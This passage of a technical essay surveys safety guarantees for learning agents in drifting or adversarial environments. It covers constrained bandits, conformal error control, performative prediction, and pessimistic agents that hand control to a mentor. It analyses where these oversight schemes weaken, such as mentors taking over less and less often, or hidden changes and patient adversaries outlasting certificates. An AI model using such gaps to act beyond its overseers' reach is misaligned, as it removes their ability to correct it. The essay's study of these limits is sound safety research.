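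After each round, the agent must also observe the complete loss and constraint functions, without noise. The theorem assumes that in every round some action satisfies the constraint by a fixed margin, though this can be a different action each time. The possible actions must form a continuous range, and both functions must be smooth and convex. Convex means that a straight line between any two points on a function's graph never runs below the graph.

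Solving the full problem in every round can be slow, so the paper also gives a faster method that uses an adjustable weight on safety, much like Ding and Lavaei's. The method lowers the weight in small steps when the last action was comfortably inside the limit, and raises it in large steps when the action was too close. The small steps keep the agent from drifting over the limit, and the large ones return it to safety before the next round. The paper shows that no single step size can do both.

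If the losses curve strongly enough, regret over T rounds grows at most as √((V_f + V_g)T), where V_f is the total change in the losses and V_g = δT is the limit on the total change in the constraints. If only the constraints change, the bound is √δ per round, ignoring constants, or 0.01 when δ = 0.0001 and 0.1 when δ = 0.01. Under constant drift, the agent can stay safe, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will catch up with the best action. For convex losses that curve less, the faster method has a much weaker bound of (V_f + V_g)^(1/7)·T^(6/7).

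A related approach is to correct each action just before the agent takes it. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* replaces any action outside the current feasible set with the nearest one inside it. The method keeps a running total of violations only to check that nothing has gone wrong. The guarantee applies to the modelled state of the system, so it depends on the model's accuracy.

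### Noise makes this much harder

On most machines, an agent can't measure its exact safety margin, and Aggarwal shows that noisy measurements can make it impossible to keep both regret and positive violation low. Suppose an agent chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and wants to go as fast as possible. In one world the speed limit is always 0.5, but the sensor reads 0.2 too high or too low at random. In the other the sensor is exact, but the limit switches at random between 0.3 and 0.7. The readings look the same in both worlds at any speed.

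At a speed of 0.5, the agent does as well as possible in the first world but exceeds the limit by 0.2 about half the time in the second. At 0.3, it is safe in both worlds but loses 0.2 per step in the first. Aggarwal proves that over 10,000 steps, any algorithm must have either an expected regret of at least about 667 in the first world or an expected violation of at least about 667 in the second. More data don't help, because this lower bound grows in proportion to the number of steps.

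If the agent knows that the noise is normally distributed and how large it is, it can eventually tell such worlds apart, but only very slowly. The lower bound per step then shrinks roughly with the square of the logarithm of time.

This doesn't contradict the results of Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, because they compare the agent's policy with the average limit in each episode. In the second world the average is always 0.5, so a steady speed of 0.5 counts as no violation, even though it exceeds the actual limit half the time. A pessimistic learner would choose a speed of 0.3 and accept the regret.

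### Which agents can keep up?

| Method | Permitted change | What the agent sees | What it has to know | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety in the Face of Adversity* | at most δ per round | exact values for all actions | δ and a safe start | every violation, to zero |
| Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues | total distance C from fixed values | its own results | minimum slack | total harm |
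| Aggarwal | any, if one action is always safe | noisy values for its own action | limits on noise and slope | worst run of steps |
| Ding and Lavaei | total within B | its own results | B, and either γ or local budgets | netted violation |
| Wei and colleagues | total within an unknown B | its own results | minimum slack | netted violation, over very long runs |

If staying well within a safety limit later can make up for breaking it earlier, an agent can track a changing world from its own results, even without knowing how much the world will change. For its average regret to fall towards zero, the total change must grow more slowly than time. If every violation counts but no single one is fatal, the agent can cope with brief disturbances, but lasting changes make the guarantee almost useless.

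If no violation is acceptable, the agent needs a drift bound, not just a variation budget. It can then stay safe and keep regret low if it sees exact values for all actions and the drift is very slow. Some agents get such feedback. For example, software that schedules power stations may be able to calculate afterwards how well any other schedule would have met the day's demand.

The factory machine is harder, because the agent gets only noisy readings of the setting it uses. TVSafeOpt, which adds a drift bound to SafeOpt, can certify settings from such readings, but its performance guarantee begins only when the environment stops changing. While the drift continues, the agent can keep only as many settings certified as it has time to re-test. If the settings are unrelated, then with the figures used earlier it can keep about five certified using only new readings for each renewal, or seven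 if it also uses older ones. To keep 1,000 such settings certified with new readings alone, it would need to test about 200 times as fast, or the machine would have to drift about 200 times as slowly.

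## What can be guaranteed against opponents and users who react?

Opponents and users can change their behaviour because of a certificate, unlike the factory machine, whose rate of wear doesn't depend on what the agent has certified.

### Why a drift bound doesn't describe an opponent

Suppose a filter lets an account pay without further checks once its record shows a low risk of fraud. A fraudster opens an account and makes 200 honest payments. Because nothing has changed in 200 steps, an engineer who estimates a drift bound from this record will choose a very small one, and the certificate will last a long time. The 201st payment is fraudulent. The record was accurate, but the fraudster made the honest payments to get the certificate.

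The engineer could instead set the drift bound to the largest change an opponent could make in one step. But an opponent who can switch from honesty to fraud between two payments can go from safe to unsafe in a single step, so every certificate would expire immediately. Limiting what the opponent can do is more useful. For example, a €50 cap on unchecked payments limits the loss from each one, whatever the opponent decides.

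### One change is enough

If constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can ensure that both regret and constraint violation grow more slowly than time. An example is a machine that runs for 1,000 steps and has two speeds. Violation is added up over the whole run, so steps under the safety limit can offset steps over it. The slow speed earns nothing and is exactly at the limit. The fast speed earns 1 unit per step but is 1 over the limit for the first 500 steps. After that, an opponent decides whether the fast speed stays 1 over the limit or drops to 1 under it.

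If conditions ease, the best plan in hindsight is to run fast throughout, which earns 1,000 with zero net violation. If they don't, the best plan is never to run fast. The agent has to choose its speed in the first half without knowing whether conditions will ease.

| Fast steps in the first half | Regret if conditions ease | Net violation if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 250 | 250 | 250 |
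| 500 | 0 | 500 |

The two figures always add up to 500, so the larger is at least 250, a quarter of the steps. In a run of a million steps, it would be at least 250,000.

This example adapts one by Liu, Jiang and Li (2022), in *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks*, where the reward changes instead of the constraint. Their agent has enough of a resource for half the steps. Each unit earns 1 in the first half and either 1 + Δ or 1 − Δ in the second, so the agent should save the resource in the first case and spend it early in the second. Whatever it does, its regret over T steps is at least TΔ/4 in one of the two cases, although the variation budget is only about Δ.

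### An opponent who waits

In the machine example, the agent can't make up for an early excess if conditions stay harsh, because the slow speed has no slack. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, prove that the problem remains even if the agent always has an action that makes up for earlier excesses. In their game, the opponent makes each step calm or hostile while the agent chooses between a bold and a cautious action:

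| | Calm step | Hostile step |
|---|---|---|
| Bold action | earns 1, and is 1 inside the limit | earns 1, and is 1 over the limit |
| Cautious action | earns 0, and is 1 inside the limit | loses 1, and is 1 inside the limit |

The agent's average violation must not stay above zero in the long run. The opponent uses a simple strategy:

1. He stays hostile until the agent's bold actions make up no more than three-quarters of all its actions so far.
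2. He then stays calm for the same number of steps, and starts again.

If the agent never becomes that cautious, the opponent stays hostile and the average violation remains above 0.5 per step. If it does, half of all steps so far have been calm by the end of each cycle. Constant boldness would then have earned 1 per step with a net violation of zero, but the agent has been bold at most 7/8 of the time, so it has earned at most 7/8 per step. The opponent can repeat this forever, so the loss per step never disappears. A better change detector wouldn't help, because the agent already sees all the opponent's past moves.

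The impossibility result depends on where the limit is. Mannor and colleagues note that the hindsight benchmark may be attainable if the limit is −1, which in this game requires every step to be 1 inside the original limit. If the opponent has been hostile even once, the best fixed mixture of actions can't include the bold action, so an agent that is always cautious does as well as the benchmark. A pessimistic learner can therefore avoid the impossibility result if its benchmark has to be equally strict, but the learner and the benchmark may both earn very little.

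### Settling for less

One way round the result is to choose a weaker benchmark. For a single constraint, Mannor and colleagues work out the highest reward that any agent can guarantee while keeping its average violation within the limit. In their game, this is 1 minus the share of hostile steps:

| Share of hostile steps | Best fixed mixture in hindsight | Highest guaranteed reward per step |
|---|---|---|
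| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An agent can achieve this by making calibrated forecasts and, at each step, playing the mixture that would be best if its forecast were right. When forecasts are calibrated, hostility occurs in about 30 per cent of the steps where the agent gave it a 30 per cent chance, for example.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, guarantee a fraction of the best reward available to an agent that ignores the constraints. They assume that one action is always at least ρ inside every limit, and that no action ever exceeds a limit by more than 1. If ρ is 0.5, an agent can take any action a third of the time and the safe one otherwise. Its expected violation is then at most 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 0.5 = 0,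 whatever the opponent does. In general, the guaranteed fraction is ρ/(1 + ρ), or about 9 per cent when ρ is 0.1, and no algorithm can guarantee more.

The agent doesn't need to be told ρ or whether it faces an opponent. If the constraints come from a fixed distribution, the same algorithm has a regret of about √T. But the guarantee lets safe steps offset harmful ones, so with ρ = 0.5, up to a third of the steps in this mixture could be harmful.

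A different benchmark is the best plan that is safe in every round but can change its actions between rounds. In the machine example, this plan runs the machine slowly for 500 steps and then fast if conditions ease. It earns 500, and an agent that never breaks the limit can almost match it. The results under a variation budget also use this kind of benchmark, so a single change doesn't invalidate them.

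In *Bandits in Flux*, Si Salem combines this benchmark with a limit on total change. In addition to his bound on netted violation, he bounds regret by about √(PT), where P is the total movement of the benchmark over T rounds. He also gives a regret bound of V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where V is the total change in rewards, and states that the smaller of the two regret bounds applies. But V doesn't include changes in the constraints, so the second regret bound can't hold in general.

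For example, suppose a fast speed always earns 1 and a slow one always earns 0, so V is zero. In each round, the fast speed has a 90 per cent chance of being 1 over the limit and is otherwise 1 inside it, while the slow speed is always 0.1 inside. An agent that can't predict the constraint can run fast only 11 per cent of the time without building up a net violation. The benchmark is set using each round's actual constraint and runs fast 18 per cent of the time. The agent's regret therefore grows in proportion to time, reaching about 700 after 10,000 rounds. This is consistent with the √(PT) bound because the benchmark moves often.

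Si Salem also assumes that the opponent fixes all rewards and constraints in advance. This allows for unexpected changes, but not for a fraudster who waits for a certificate before acting. In his simulation with 25 actions, the rewards and constraints shifted across the actions at regular intervals, regardless of what the agent did. His method had lower costs and less constraint violation than the Gaussian-process method of Deng and colleagues.

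### Guarantees that weaken with the amount of change

A guarantee can also cover every possible amount of change if it weakens as the change grows. Stradi and colleagues prove bounds of this kind in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*. Their bounds grow as √T + C, where C measures the change. In the machine example, the fast speed is 1 over the limit for 500 steps and 1 inside it for 500, so C is 1,000 if conditions ease. The bound is then too weak to be useful, as the impossibility result implies it must be. But if an opponent can disturb only a few rounds, C stays small and the bound limits the damage.

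How long the damage lasts depends on which results the agent sees. Suppose a profitable action is normally 0.5 inside the limit, but an opponent puts it 1 over the limit in each of the first ten rounds, so C is 15. If the agent sees the results of every action, the average for this one after 1,000 rounds is still 0.485 inside the limit, and the opponent's influence has almost disappeared. If the agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, its caution may lead it to drop this one after ten bad readings and never try it again.

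This is why the version for agents that see only their own results begins with forced trials. With n trials of each action, the regret bound is about n + CT/n and the violation bound is about n + C (if n is at least √T). For a million rounds and C = 1,000, ignoring constants:

| Forced trials of each action | Regret bound | Violation bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 11,000 |
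| 32,000 | 63,000 | 33,000 |

With 1,000 trials per action, the regret bound is useless because it is no lower than 1 per round, the most an agent can lose. More trials make it useful but also allow more harm. This version also requires a single action that is strictly safe in every round, whereas a mixture of actions is enough if the agent sees everything. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some extra regret is unavoidable when the agent sees only its own results.

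### Keeping the average error rate on target

Online conformal methods make no assumption about how the world changes. They adjust their caution after each result so that the long-run error rate approaches a chosen target. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, apply this to forecasts that give a range, such as a range for tomorrow's share price volatility. An error is an outcome outside the range. The method updates a number αₜ after each forecast:

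αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ gives a wider range. With a target of 5 per cent and γ = 0.005, an error lowers αₜ by 0.00475 and a success raises it by 0.00025, so 19 successes offset one error.

The proof relies on αₜ never leaving the interval from 0 to 1 by more than one step. When αₜ is below 0, the range includes every possible value, so no error can occur and αₜ rises. When αₜ is above 1, the range is empty, so an error is certain and αₜ falls. The long-run error rate therefore has to approach the target, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. If αₜ starts at 0.05, the average error rate over T steps is within 191/T of the target. That is 0.2 percentage points over 100,000 steps, but 19 points over 1,000.

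An average error rate of exactly 5 per cent still allows all the errors to come in a row. After 950 successes, αₜ has risen from 0.05 to 0.2875, and 50 consecutive errors then bring it back to 0.05. The error rate over the 1,000 steps is 5 per cent, but the method is wrong at each of the last 50. A more patient opponent could allow 3,800 successes and then cause 200 errors in a row. The method makes this easier because it narrows its ranges during the run of successes.

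Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices with a target error rate of 10 per cent. During the 2008 financial crisis, a version that didn't adapt failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target. But they measured the error rate over periods of 500 trading days, so 50 errors would meet the target even if they fell on 50 trading days in a row. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, and the user doesn't need to know the size of the change. These bounds are weaker when the right setting changes a lot within the period, as it would in a surprise attack.

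*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) uses the same idea to adjust SafeOpt's multiplier β. Its method, Safe-BOCP, raises β after each unsafe trial and lowers it slightly after each safe one. After too many unsafe trials, β becomes infinite and the agent may use only its starting settings, which it knows to be safe. If the safety readings are free of noise, the share of unsafe trials over the whole run never exceeds the target. With noisy readings, this holds with a chosen probability.

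Safe-BOCP doesn't require the user to know B, the limit on the function's norm that SafeOpt's theorem requires. KCLIP's *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2024), a summary by the research group, reports that SafeOpt missed the safety requirement in a film recommendation test and Safe-BOCP met it. The constraint function in this work doesn't change over time. However, when readings are noise-free, the proof relies only on counting unsafe trials and on the starting settings being safe, so it would also work in a changing world if those settings stayed safe. The starting settings would then be a fallback, and would need the same evidence as any other fallback.

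A target of 5 per cent allows 50 unsafe trials in 1,000. If each unsafe trial has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the machine, an agent that uses all 50 meets its target but has a 39 per cent chance of destroying the machine. The method is better suited to film recommendations, where a bad choice wastes a viewer's evening.

### Users who change because of the agent

Users can invalidate a certificate without meaning any harm. Suppose a side road is safe for up to 300 cars an hour, and months of counts show that it carries 100. A navigation app certifies the road as safe and shows drivers a forecast of 100 cars, so many of them switch to it because it looks quiet. If the app forecasts θ cars, the road gets 500 − 0.5θ. The forecast of 100 brings 450 cars, which makes the road unsafe. Longer counts before the launch would not have helped, because they would only have measured traffic without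 the app more precisely.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general account of models that change the data they predict. Deploying a model θ produces a data distribution, D(θ), that depends on the model. The model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ), so retraining on that distribution would return the same model. A stable model need not be the best choice, because deploying another model might produce data that are easier to predict.

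The app can reach a stable point by repeatedly replacing its forecast with the latest count. The forecasts are then 100, 450, 275, 363, 319 and so on, and they settle at 333. The forecast is then correct, but the road is still over its limit. A forecast of 420 would bring only 290 cars and keep the road safe, but the next retraining would replace it because it is wrong.

Retraining also doesn't always settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that convergence is guaranteed if people's sensitivity to the model is below a threshold that depends on the loss function. With squared error the threshold is 1, and the sensitivity in this example is 0.5. If each extra car in the forecast deterred 1.2 drivers instead of 0.5, and the stable point stayed the same, the forecasts would soon alternate between zero and 733.

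*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) needs no limit on how strongly people react, because it chooses a model at random each time from a stable mixture. Stable means that no single model would do appreciably better on the data that the mixture causes. But this guarantee is about average prediction loss, so some of the models could still send too many cars down the side road.

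To certify the road, the engineers have to measure how drivers react to the app, which they can do in small steps. If the app first shows its forecast of 100 cars to 10 per cent of drivers, traffic rises from 100 to 135 cars. If the engineers know that each further 10 per cent adds at most 50 cars, they can certify a launch to 40 per cent of drivers, because traffic will be at most 285. SafeOpt expands its safe set in the same way, but it varies a machine's settings instead of the share of drivers. The method fails if drivers react slowly. If they take a month to change their routes, engineers who count cars after one week will certify a launch that becomes unsafe three weeks later.

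## Would unlimited computing power solve the problem?

Most of the guarantees so far depend on a simple model of how the world can change, such as a drift bound, a list of contexts or an estimate of how drivers react to a forecast. An agent with unlimited computing power could instead consider every kind of change that a computer can simulate and weigh each against its data. Nobody can build such an agent, but researchers can prove theorems about it that help to show which difficulties more computing power would remove.

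### A pessimist that considers every computable world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic learner of this kind. It has an endless list of world-models. Each gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, based on the agent's next action and everything that has happened so far. Because the whole history counts, a model can describe a machine that wears out or a fraudster who makes 200 honest payments before he cheats. The agent gives each model ν a prior weight w(ν), which is its initial probability that ν is the true one. At every step it does the following:

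1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the latest results well gain weight.
2. It takes the most probable models, one after another, until their combined weight exceeds β, a number just below 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is.
3. For each policy, it computes the expected reward under each of these models, with later rewards counting for less. The lowest result is the policy's pessimistic value, and the agent picks the policy with the highest one.
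4. It draws a world-model and a model of its mentor at random, according to their weights, and computes what that mentor would earn in that world. It lets the mentor choose the action if this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

For example, suppose only three models of the factory machine are left, and the slow speed is worth 0.5 in all of them. In the first, which has a weight of 90 per cent, the fast speed is worth 0.8. In the second, which has 9 per cent, it is worth 0.6. In the third, which has 1 per cent, the fast speed wrecks the machine and earns nothing. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models and picks the fast speed. With β = 0.995, it must also consider the third, so it stays with the slow speed.

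Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy gets at least as much reward as the mentor's would from the same position, and the probability that it asks her falls to zero. The agent can also outperform her. For example, if she chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, and one gives twice as much reward as the other, the agent will choose the better one more than half the time.

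These results also hold in changing worlds, and they don't require a drift bound or a change detector. But they do require the true world and the mentor's policy to be on the agent's lists, and they give no upper limit on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

### The rival model in which reward stops

The safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. An event E can be anything that a computer can recognise from the history up to and including the latest action, within limits on time and memory. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

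(1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

Here μ is the true model and w(μ) is its prior weight. The agent may ignore a share 1 − β of its belief. The rival model μ_E is identical to μ until E happens, after which the reward is always zero. The constant c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ) is the ratio of the rival's prior weight to the true model's.

The proof runs as follows:

1. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no data can favour one over the other. The rival's weight therefore stays at c_E times the true model's weight.
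2. The models that the agent ignores have a combined weight of less than 1 − β. As long as the rival's weight is above 1 − β, it must be among those the agent considers.
3. Any policy that causes E immediately then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent prefers another policy or, if they all have a value of zero, asks the mentor.
4. This protection can fail only if the true model loses so much weight that the rival drops out. Data from the true world seldom do that. The probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.
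5. The rival starts with a weight of c_E · w(μ) and drops out only if it falls to 1 − β or below. Setting k to the ratio of these two numbers gives the bound.

With β = 0.999999, w(μ) = 0.1 and c_E = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 per cent. The designers don't have to describe E to the agent, or even think of it, as long as the rival has sufficient weight. The same calculation covers all events with c_E of at least 0.01 at once.

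The product c_E · w(μ) equals w(μ_E), so the protection depends only on the rival's prior weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first N actions and using the resulting weights as the new prior, which could raise the true model's weight considerably. The rival's weight rises with it, because both models predict the same data.

### A hidden change as an event

Cohen and Hutter do not apply the theorem to hidden changes, so this example extends their argument. Suppose the agent has often used the fast speed safely, and then a guide rail cracks. "The agent uses the fast speed" already has a precedent, so the theorem offers no protection against it. "The agent uses the fast speed while the rail is cracked" would be unprecedented, but nobody can recognise it from the history if nothing there reveals the crack.

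The history does show how many steps have passed, so "the agent uses the fast speed after step T" is a valid event. This event is unprecedented when step T passes, however often the agent used the fast speed before. So if β is high enough, the agent will probably leave the first use after step T to the mentor, even if nothing seems to have changed.

The rival model has to specify T, which takes extra bits, and a common prior for such agents halves a model's weight for each additional bit in its description. The table assumes that w(μ) is 0.1 and that the event adds the stated number of bits to the true model's description.

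| Extra bits | c_E | Bound with β = 0.999999 | 1 − β needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.03% | 3 × 10^-5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1% | 10^-6 |
| 15 | 3 × 10^-5 | 33% | 3 × 10^-8 |
| 17 | 8 × 10^-6 | none | 8 × 10^-9 |
| 20 | 10^-6 | none | 10^-9 |
| 50 | 9 × 10^-16 | none | 9 × 10^-19 |

The bound reaches 100 per cent when c_E falls to 10^-5, which corresponds to a description of about 17 bits, or two characters of ordinary text. For smaller values of c_E, the agent may still be cautious, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Specifying one step in a million usually takes about 20 bits, and describing the rest of the event takes more bits. A round number such as step 2^19 has a shorter description, but rails are no more likely to crack at round-numbered steps than at others.

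The product of c_E and w(μ) stays as small as before if the true model already specifies that the rail cracks at step T. The rival can then reuse that date with few extra bits, but w(μ) can't realistically be 0.1. Before step T, no data can distinguish this model from others that put the crack at a different step. If a million dates are equally plausible, each of these models has a weight of at most one millionth. The 20 bits for the date have moved from c_E to w(μ).

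An engineer could instead raise β until the theorem covered every date in the first million steps. The agent would then leave the first use of the fast speed after every date to the mentor. Since every use is the first since the step before, the agent would never use the fast speed on its own during those steps. The theorem can therefore guarantee protection against a crack on an unknown date only if the agent is nearly useless during that time.

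Unlimited computing power helps more if the changes follow a pattern that the agent can learn. If a rail has a 0.01 per cent chance of cracking at each step, the true model needs no expiry date, because it already implies that a rail found intact has a 5 per cent chance of being cracked after 513 steps without a test. A Bayesian agent that has learned this rate can work out its own expiry dates without an engineer's drift bound. But it can learn the rate from experience only after somebody has seen enough rails crack.

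### What a mentor would have to know

The theorem guarantees little about what happens after the event first occurs. If the rail has already cracked when the mentor tries the fast speed after step T, she jams the machine herself. If nothing goes wrong in her trial, the event has happened, and the agent may use the fast speed from then on. If the rail cracks a week later, the agent needs a new date and a new rival.

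Another of Cohen and Hutter's results seems to help here. As β approaches 1, it becomes almost certain that the agent will never take an action that the mentor would never take in the same situation. The mentor's policy may depend on the entire history, so she can refuse in June what she allowed in January. But the result assumes that a computer can recognise from the history which actions she would refuse.

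In the model, the mentor's choices depend only on chance and the history that the agent has also seen. A real mechanic can look at the rail herself. That makes her much more useful, but it also means the theorem doesn't cover her. The agent treats her choice as a sample from a policy, although it may be evidence about a crack that the agent can't see.

The agent also asks less often as time goes on, even though a rail can crack at any age. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends keeping a learning agent close to a pessimistic imitator of a trusted person. The imitator asks for help when it is unsure. The paper cites a proof that the cube of the imitator's probability of asking, summed over all steps, is finite. For example, the probability could be 1/√t at step t. The imitator would then ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, but only about one every 1,000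 steps by the end.

In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of β that people could trust. It might never become much better than its mentor. One reader replied that this kind of conservative agent can't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. In a changing world, an emergency may require an action nobody has taken before, and the agent would have to leave that to the mentor, who may not be there in time.

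### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the agent and strengthens some of the results. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has been getting high rewards, trying something new can bring little gain but, under these models, might bring a large loss. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best policy falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

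Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. This guarantee has no failure probability and doesn't depend on the true model's weight. It also extends to repetitions, because the agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if

n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E) − C),

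with logarithms to base 2. If the right-hand side is 1,000, mentors have to cause the first 36 occurrences. For "the fast speed after step T", this means 36 trials by mentors under the new conditions before the agent uses it. But the protection still halves with every bit, so an event with a description ten bits longer gets no guarantee at all.

Their measure of novelty treats dates in the same way as the argument above. A step can count as novel merely because its number has a short description, and a mentor then takes over even though nothing unusual has happened. The novelty of all the steps in a history, however long, adds up to less than 1, so the number of steps novel enough to guarantee a handover is at most proportional to L. The world can keep changing after these guaranteed handovers have run out.

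Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen also bound how quickly the agent learns. In their schedule, a random handover starts with probability t^(−1/3) at step t and lasts ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, and leaving out the safety handovers, this gives:

| Step | Average wait for a random handover | Length of the handover | Mentor's share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
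| One million | 100 steps | 230 steps | 70% |
| One billion | 1,000 steps | 345 steps | 26% |
| One trillion | 10,000 steps | 461 steps | 4% |

The share of steps that mentors handle does fall towards zero, but they handle most of the first million steps. Later, thousands of steps may pass after a hidden change before a mentor has a chance to notice it.

### Why an agent that keeps exploring meets disaster

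An agent could instead explore until it was sure of finding the best policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examine the consequences of this approach in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. This standard is modest in that an agent in a trap meets it, because no agent could do better from there.

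The proof uses a rival model that promises heaven:

1. Suppose the agent tries a dangerous action only ten times and then gives it up.
2. In some computable world, everything is the same as in the true one until the eleventh trial, after which the agent receives the maximum reward for ever.
3. The agent's data are the same in both worlds, so it would also give up the action in the second one and miss the reward.
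4. An agent that is optimal in every computable world therefore has to make the eleventh trial. The same argument applies to the twelfth and to every later one.

If every trial carries at least some fixed risk of destroying the agent, endless trials make its destruction certain.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the true world must not offer close to the maximum reward for ever, since an agent receiving it would have no reason to explore. Second, the agent must keep encountering situations from which some computable policy would cause the disaster within a fixed number of steps and with at least some fixed probability. If the second condition stops holding, perhaps because someone has locked the fast speed, the agent survives but has lost an ability. This is why the title includes incapacitation as the alternative. An agent that only has to be optimal on average over time faces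 nearly the same choice.

The heaven model predicts endless reward after the next trial, while the rival model in Cohen and Hutter's proof predicts none. Both fit all the data so far, so more computing power can't refute either of them. The designer has to decide which one should guide the agent. An agent guided by heaven models eventually destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, while one guided by the opposite models passes up actions that may have become safe.

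In an online discussion of the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that the agent has to prepare for universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. Someone who knows that they won't change can do well with much less exploration. The reply was that although people can be fairly sure about physics, more realistic uncertainties still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. A factory's engineers face this kind of uncertainty because guide rails sometimes crack.

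### A perfect reasoner that stops looking

A Bayesian agent that maximises its expected reward avoids this fate, because it may decide that another trial isn't worth the risk. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent whose models include all computable worlds. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with a small example involving a hidden change. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability one half to B never improving and divides the rest among all the steps at which B could improve, with later steps less likely. The discount factor is 0.9.

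At the start there is a 25 per cent chance that B already gives a reward of 1. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B will ever improve is now 1 in 103, so another trial is worth at most 0.46 and the agent never tries B again. If B improves at step 500, the agent loses half of the possible reward at every later step, although its reasoning was correct.

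With different beliefs about change, the agent would keep testing. If B had a 1 per cent chance of improving at each step, the chance that it had improved would exceed 9 per cent after ten steps without a trial, and another test would be better than never testing again. When someone in the online discussion asked why designers shouldn't just aim for Bayesian optimality, the author answered that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior.

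A wrong prior can also make the agent reckless. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents on a bandit problem in which an option with a high reward may be a trap. Bayesian agents that wrongly expected a mostly safe world chose the trapped option repeatedly and suffered many catastrophes. Another agent assigned no probabilities to "safe" and "risky" worlds and judged each option by its outcome in the worse of the two. Bayesian agents that correctly expected mostly risky worlds behaved almost identically to this agent. A faster computer would not have helped the misinformed agents, because their mistake was in the prior.

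Cohen and colleagues' remedy is Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to her more often when it expects to learn more from her. They tested a simplified version on a 10 by 10 grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that imposed a large, permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps. This supports their case against self-directed exploration, but the traps never moved. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Mentee is safe when it acts on its own.

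### Delegation as a middle course

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, looks for an agent that avoids traps and still comes close to the best possible policy, with a bound on how much reward it loses. She starts with two possible worlds. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b traps the agent in a state with no reward. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent can't be sure of choosing correctly on its first move without outside knowledge, however much it computes.

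Kosoy's agent gets this knowledge by sometimes letting an advisor act. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state she must have more than some minimum chance of choosing the best long-run action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor. It works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for it.
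2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on its list. If the advisor would never take this action under one of them, the agent lets her act instead.
3. It updates its beliefs after every step and permanently removes hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

The agent can take an action itself if all remaining hypotheses agree that the advisor might take it, even if it has never seen her do so in exactly the same state. Total regret then grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4), where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 and ten delegations. But with ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who picks the best action at least a tenth of the time, the known constant factors multiply the regret bound by more than 70, so the bound is informative only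 for horizons of about 28 million steps or more.

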